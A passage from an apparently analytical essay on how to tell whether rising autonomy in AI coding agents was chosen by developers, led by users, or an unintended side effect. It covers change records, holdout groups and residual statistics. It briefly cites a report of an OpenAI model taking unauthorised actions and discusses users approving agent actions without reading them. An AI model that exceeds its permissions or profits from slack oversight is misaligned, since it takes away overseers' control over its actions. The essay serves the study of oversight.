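One objection is that users want fewer interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and the large share of redundant questions in *PersonaCUABench* supports cutting some of them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and grouping related actions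 so that users can review them together.

The disagreement is about whether users' satisfaction shows which interruptions are safe to remove. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the failures they considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. People may therefore be content with fewer prompts partly because they haven't noticed the failures. The complaint that gave the study its title also supports the reply less than it seems to. A Reddit user described "babysitting" an agent because it so often strayed from the request, and fewer prompts wouldn't stop it from straying.

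A rise in autonomy is developer-chosen if a company removes approval prompts, even when it does so because users asked. The rise is user-led if users approve without reading, and it becomes a side effect when training on those approvals teaches the model to ask less. Planting known errors in an agent's output, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would show whether users still check it. To test how careless approvals affect training, a developer could train one version of a model on all approvals and another only on those that an independent reviewer had confirmed. If the first version asked fewer questions on the same tasks, careless approvals would be the likely cause.

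## What would show a rise that no developer chose

When a new model and a new default arrive in the same month, an analyst who compares usage before and after will attribute the whole rise in autonomy to whichever change they are studying. Separate estimates for each cause can therefore add up to more than the rise, or leave part of it unexplained, which looks like autonomy drift. A company that wants to know how much of a rise nobody chose has to estimate the causes together and start preparing before the rise begins.

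### Keeping a change record

Preparation starts with a dated record of every change to models, defaults, prices, usage limits and features. The record should also cover new classifiers and sampling methods, promotional credits and internal campaigns, because these can also shift a usage series. Each entry should give the dates when each group of users received the change, the purpose of the change, and how far the team expected it to move each autonomy indicator. The following entries are invented.

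| Date | Change | Who received it | Purpose | Expected effect on the auto-approve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | New model | Everyone | More accurate code | None |
| March 10 | Command for scheduling tasks | Paid plans first | Longer unattended work | +2 points |
| March 17 | Shorter approval message | Everyone | Less text to read | None |
| April 1 | Sessions that switch to auto-approve midway now count as auto-approved | Nobody (only the statistic changed) | Fuller count | +2 points |

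The team should fill in the last two columns when it approves a change, because people who already know that auto-approval rose may misremember what they wanted in March.

Outsiders can assemble only a rough version of such a record. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that the Codex desktop app launched in February and that weekly Codex users have grown more than sixfold since then. Johnston and colleagues report growth of more than fivefold since January 1, a longer period. Both statements can be true because "more than" sets no upper limit, but readers can't tell from them how fast Codex was growing before the app came out.

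The analyst should also write down predictions before looking at the data, naming the indicator, the group of users, the date and the approximate size of each expected change. Six indicators, each split by plan and level of experience, can easily make 20 series. If each has a 5% chance of showing a rise that is only noise, and the series are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Without a written prediction, the analyst will easily find a launch or a user habit that seems to explain the false alarm.

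A prediction also has to be specific enough that later data could prove it wrong. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic said it expected the interruption rate in Claude Code to level off eventually, as users settle into a stable way of supervising. Publishing that in advance is useful, but almost any later figure would fit a prediction with no date or level. A stricter prediction might be that users with more than 750 sessions will interrupt between 8% and 10% of turns for the rest of the year.

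### Holding users, tasks, model and product constant

The main test compares the same users, doing the same kinds of task on the same versions of the model and product, at two different times. Suppose several thousand volunteers keep the March model and the March product until September, at unchanged prices and limits. The company scores both months by the same rule and finds that the average volunteer's auto-approve rate rose by 3 points on the same kinds of task. A new model, feature, or classifier can't explain this rise, and neither can an influx of customers. The most likely explanation is that the volunteers' habits changed.

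However, comparing only matched tasks misses one kind of user-led change, in which people give an unchanged agent more autonomy by handing it bigger jobs. The analyst should therefore run the comparison twice, once on matched tasks and once on everything the volunteers did. If the rise is 3 points on matched tasks and 5 points overall, the other 2 points come from changes in the work people brought.

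Earlier decisions can still affect usage after the product is frozen. If a feature launched in February is still spreading by word of mouth in April, the volunteers' rate will keep rising because of a launch that came before the test. The change record helps identify such launches. A rise caused by one should slow as more people discover the feature, and it should be concentrated among people who use it.

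The experiment by Chiatti and colleagues, in which willingness to delegate grew from one task to the next, is a small version of this comparison. The researchers had generated the AI's answers in advance, so the system could not improve during the session. When they adjusted for differences between the seven videos, the odds of choosing more delegation still rose by 24% per task, although the 95% interval ran from no change to a 53% rise. The experiment shows that the comparison is feasible, but a session of about 15 minutes can't show whether habits keep changing for months.

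### A residual of two points

If the company has no such volunteers, it can estimate the effect of each known cause separately and subtract them all from the rise, which leaves the residual. Suppose the auto-approve rate in the invented example rises by 12 points, and the analyst makes these estimates.

| Part of the rise | Estimate (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 2 | 0.5 |
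| Mix of users and tasks | 4 | 0.7 |
| Launches | 3 | 1.0 |
| Models | 1 | 0.8 |
| Residual | 2 | 1.5 |

A standard error describes how far an estimate would typically vary by chance. If the errors are independent and the company knows the 12-point total precisely, the standard error of the residual is

√(0.5² + 0.7² + 1.0² + 0.8²) = √2.38 ≈ 1.54.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.0 points, which gives a 95% interval for the residual of about −1 to 5 points. That interval includes zero, so the calculation doesn't show drift. It also doesn't rule drift out, because 5 points would be a large part of the rise.

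To distinguish a residual of 2 points from zero, the analyst would have to shrink all four standard errors by about a third, which takes roughly 2.3 times as much data for each estimate. Even if the analyst knew the effect of the launches exactly, the other three errors would leave a margin of error of 2.3 points, which is still larger than the residual.

The errors may also not be independent. When a model and a feature come out close together, an analysis that overestimates the effect of one usually underestimates the effect of the other, so the errors partly cancel. If the two estimates have a correlation of −0.5, the margin on the residual falls to about 2.5 points. If the analyst compares both with the same unusual group of waiting users, the two estimates may be wrong in the same direction, and a correlation of +0.5 widens the margin to 3.5 points.

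### Why a residual never proves drift

Even if more data showed a residual of 2 points with a margin of only half a point, that would not prove drift. A residual contains the effects of everything the analyst failed to measure, including unrecorded decisions. For example, if an engineer raised the usage limit for heavy users to encourage longer runs but didn't record the change, its effect would appear in the residual even though the change was deliberate.

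Causes can also interact. Suppose that a new model and a new default have these effects on an indicator, in points:

| | Old default | New default |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | +3 |
| New model | +2 | +10 |

The new default lets the agent act without asking, but it adds only 3 points with the old model, which soon gets stuck. The new model gets stuck less often but adds only 2 points while it still has to wait for approvals. Together, the changes remove both obstacles and raise the indicator by 10 points. An analyst who measured each change alone and subtracted both effects from the total would have a 5-point residual, none of which came from users or an unrecorded decision.

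The order in which the analyst considers the changes determines how much credit each gets. If the model comes first, it gets 2 points and the default gets the other 8. If the default comes first, it gets 3 and the model gets 7. The Shapley average, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, takes the mean over all possible orders:

model = (2 + 7)/2 = 4.5, default = (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5.

The two shares add up to 10, so no artificial residual remains. The method quickly becomes demanding as the number of changes grows. Four changes have 24 possible orders and 16 combinations, and the analyst needs the indicator's value for every combination. Past data usually contain only the combinations that customers received. To measure the two changes here, a company would assign users at random to four groups, one for each cell of the table.

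The Shapley average is a fair way to divide credit, but it can't predict the effect of reversing a change, which a company needs to know if it wants to undo a rise. Restoring the old default while keeping the new model would lower the indicator from 10 to 2, a fall of 8 points, although the Shapley average credits the default with only 5.5.

The developer may or may not have chosen the interaction. If one team expected 2 points from the model, another expected 3 from the default, and nobody considered the combination, the extra 5 points are a side effect. If the company released them together to get all 10, it chose the whole rise. The usage data would be identical in both cases, so only the expected effects in the change record could show which one happened.

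The parts of the rise that the analyst has explained can also include drift. In the invented record, the shorter approval message was meant to save reading. If it accounts for 1 of the 3 points under launches, that point is a side effect and therefore drift, even though the analyst knows which change caused it. Even with a residual of zero, the decomposition would show only which events caused the rise, not what they were meant to achieve.

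### Positive evidence

A convincing case for drift therefore needs to rule out other causes and include positive evidence of drift. Five kinds of positive evidence are particularly useful.

| Evidence | What it supports | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator rises in a holdout without the new features | User-led change | The holdout stays flat while the indicator rises for everyone else |
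| The indicator rises among the same customers on a pinned model | User-led change | It rises only when customers upgrade |
| The rise begins before the matching feature exists | User-led change | It begins at the release, and only for users who have the feature |
| Loops built by users account for more of the work | User-led change | The growth comes from loops built into the product |
| Internal records show a different aim for the change that caused the rise | Side effect | A plan, target or reward that includes greater autonomy |

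A holdout is the best way to separate user-led change from side effects. If users are changing their own habits, the indicator should rise even in the holdout group, which has not received the developer's latest changes. A side effect should appear only among users who received the change that caused it. A flat indicator in the holdout is therefore evidence for a side effect and against user-led change, as long as the group is large enough to detect a rise.

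The holdout group has to be kept from the suspected cause of the rise. Users who lack the new features but receive the new model can still show a side effect of its training. Customers on a pinned model avoid that side effect but may receive a new approval screen. Only a group that keeps both the old model and the old product avoids both changes, and even these users may copy colleagues who have the new version.

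Timing can rule out a feature as the origin of a practice. People ran Ralph loops for months before Anthropic's plugin came out, so the plugin can't have started the practice, though it could still have caused most of the later growth. Companies also test features privately before release, so the relevant date is when the first users got access, not when the company announced the feature.

Data on what users build is most informative when the company records who built it, as it can for skills in Codex. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of active Codex users who invoked any skill in a week rose from 5.4% on March 1, 2026 to 26.6% on June 11. They distinguish skills that OpenAI preinstalls or distributes from custom skills, which may contain a team's writing standards or the steps for a recurring report. Most of the growth came from custom skills and plugins, which are packages that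 add skills and connections to other software.

Separate monthly figures from OpenAI on custom skills, for the same users, would show how far users are building their own routines. But a custom skill isn't a loop, and someone who invokes one may watch every step. OpenAI also built the system that runs custom skills and presumably wanted people to use it, so it may have chosen the early growth after launch.

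To establish that a rise in autonomy was a side effect of a product change, a company needs three results. The indicator rises more among users who received the change than among similar users who didn't, the new version stops or asks less often than the old one on the same tasks, and the company's records show that the change had another purpose. The explanation fails if the indicator rises just as much among users who didn't receive the change, or if more autonomy was one of the goals. If both versions behave alike on the same tasks, the change had no direct effect on the agent, but it may still have altered users' habits.

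The written purpose of a change isn't always complete. A team may describe a change as "improving the experience" when everyone involved knows that it will reduce approvals. The measures the team used to decide on the release are stronger evidence of its aims. If the team counted fewer confirmation prompts as a success, greater autonomy was one of those aims, even if the announcement didn't mention it.

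All of this assumes that a higher indicator means more autonomy, which also needs checking. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording how much of each task a person hands over, what checks they then make, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. They argue that a person who hands over a lot and recovers control promptly may oversee the AI better than one who hands over little and checks nothing. They have not yet tried the method. In their experiment, participants who reported high trust still chose to check the AI's work or reject its help in 79% of cases, so reported trust is a poor substitute for a record of what people do.

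Companies could also ask users why they changed their settings. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their usage and found that those who use Claude in more automated ways think AI can do more of their work. Anthropic notes that this belief could be a result of delegating or the reason for it. Surveying people shortly after they turn on auto-approve, and again some months later, would help establish which came first.

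### From a residual to a finding

Suppose the company in the invented example had also kept a random group of users on the old model and the old product. Suppose also that, by the same counting rule, these users' own auto-approve rates rose by an average of 2 points, with a standard error of 0.4 points. The 95% interval would then run from 1.2 to 2.8 points. A standard error that small would require about 5,600 users if individual changes have a standard deviation of 30 points.

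The estimate is 2 points, the same as the residual, but the new versions can't explain this rise. Its margin is only 0.8 points because the company measured the change directly instead of subtracting four uncertain numbers. If old launches and spillovers can't explain the rise either, it is user-led.

The change record then shows which of the explained points no developer intended. Suppose a separate experiment finds that the scheduling command caused 2 of the 3 points from launches and the shorter approval message caused 1. Developers expected and chose the command's 2 points, but the message's point was a side effect. The new model's 1 point would also be a side effect, because the team wanted accuracy and expected no change in auto-approval, though its standard error of 0.8 means the true effect may be zero. The best estimate of drift is then 4 of the 12 points. An analyst who looked only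 at the residual would find the 2 user-led points but miss the 2 side effects.

### What the published series show

None of the published series includes a holdout, a group on a pinned model, or internal records of the developer's aims. Some still support the drift explanation more strongly than others.

Anthropic's auto-approve figures are the best evidence for user-led change, because users had to turn the setting on themselves. But heavy users may have turned it on from the start, and average autonomy across Claude Code could have stayed flat over the same months if enough beginners joined.

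The longest Claude Code turns started getting longer in autumn 2025, before several of the suggested causes. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) dates the broader shift towards agents to the start of 2026, when ordinary people began to let tools such as Codex and Claude Code work on their desktops, so that shift can't have started the trend. Product improvements and a change in the jobs that heavy users brought are still possible causes.

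OpenAI explains the rise in Codex task length differently, saying that users moved to longer and harder tasks as Codex got better at working independently. If OpenAI made that improvement so that people would delegate more, it at least partly chose the rise. OpenAI does not compare these users with any who kept an older model. The user base was also changing quickly, and The Next Web reports that use by individual non-developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025.

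The directive share has been the least consistent measure, rising for part of 2025 and then falling. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* describes the November figures, in which 52% of conversations were collaborative, as a shift back towards collaboration. Steadily growing trust would not produce such a fall unless something else outweighed it. Both the rise and the fall are uncertain, however, because Anthropic's classifier changed.

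| Series | Positive evidence of drift so far | Most useful missing evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's longest turns, from under 25 to over 45 minutes | Growth began before some of the suggested causes | Turn lengths for the same users on one model and one product version | User-led change plausible but not shown |
| Auto-approve by experience, from about 20% to over 40% of sessions | Users had to turn it on themselves | The same users' rates from their first session onwards | User-led for some people; no rise over time shown |
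| Directive share in Claude's chat product, from 27% to 39%, then 32% | None | A weekly series scored by one classifier | Drift not shown |
| Codex users with a request over eight hours, from 2.1% to 25.6% | Growing use of custom skills, which is indirect | A rate per request for the same users, and OpenAI's aims | Drift not shown; probably developer-chosen in part |
| Sunday's share of business tokens at Ramp, from 9.8% to 6.3% | None, since the share fell | Records of who started and checked each run, for the same customers | No sign of a growing share of round-the-clock agents; weekday autonomy unknown |

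The last conclusion is narrower than the title of Kharazian's post, *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*. The weekly pattern is evidence against a growing share of agents that run nonstop, but not against agents whose tasks arrive Monday to Friday.

### What outsiders can and cannot establish

Outsiders can often rule out causes. They can use public release dates alone to show that a feature came too late to start a trend, and simple arithmetic to show that a change in counting could have produced a rise. They could also run successive models on the same tasks to see whether newer ones ask for help less often, but this would not show whether the developer intended the change.

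A business customer can run a more controlled test on its own staff. Claude Code can export usage records through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data, and Jellyfish Research used similar records in its study. A firm that keeps its engineers on the same model and software version for six months can measure whether they approve fewer actions or leave the agent alone for longer. If they do, and the firm hasn't encouraged it, that is good evidence of user-led change among those engineers, though the firm can't assume that other customers changed in the same way.

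Public repositories allow independent measurement on a larger scale. Epoch AI examined 7,524 merged changes to OpenAI's public Codex code from April 2025 to June 2026, the work of roughly 500 GitHub accounts. Three AI models estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's merged work would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours by these estimates.

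Anyone can download the same changes and score them again with another model, which isn't possible with private conversations. But the estimates concern the size of the finished work, so they can't show whether a contributor ran one agent unattended, supervised several at once or merged a week's work in a day. The repository also belongs to an AI company, whose contributors may be unusually quick to adopt agents.

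Billing data also provide indirect evidence. Ramp Economics Lab treats cached tokens, which are text that a provider has stored from an earlier request, as a proxy for agentic use because an agent resends much of the same material at every step. It found that cached tokens' share of Google's token usage is less than half their share of its competitors' usage. However, developers also use caches to save money. OpenClaw's software began to use Claude's cache more efficiently in April 2026, which probably raised its share of cached tokens even where its agents did nothing new.

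Outsiders cannot establish from usage data alone that a rise was a side effect, because they don't know what the developer was trying to achieve. They also usually cannot see unannounced experiments or tell how much of a published average comes from new customers.

The company's own explanation may be the only one available, and the company benefits more from some explanations than others. Saying that users trust the product more or that the model has improved helps to sell it, whereas saying that the model became more independent by accident is embarrassing. An admission of an unintended effect, such as OpenAI's account of its long-running model's unauthorised actions, is therefore more credible than a claim that users have learned to trust an agent.

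An auditor with access to internal records could check such claims without publishing customers' data. The auditor would need the change record with its original dates, the results for every holdout, and the measures teams used to decide what to release. The auditor should also look for changes missing from the record, for example by comparing it with the history of the product's code and settings. Otherwise, a company could make a deliberate rise in autonomy look like drift by leaving the decision out of the record.
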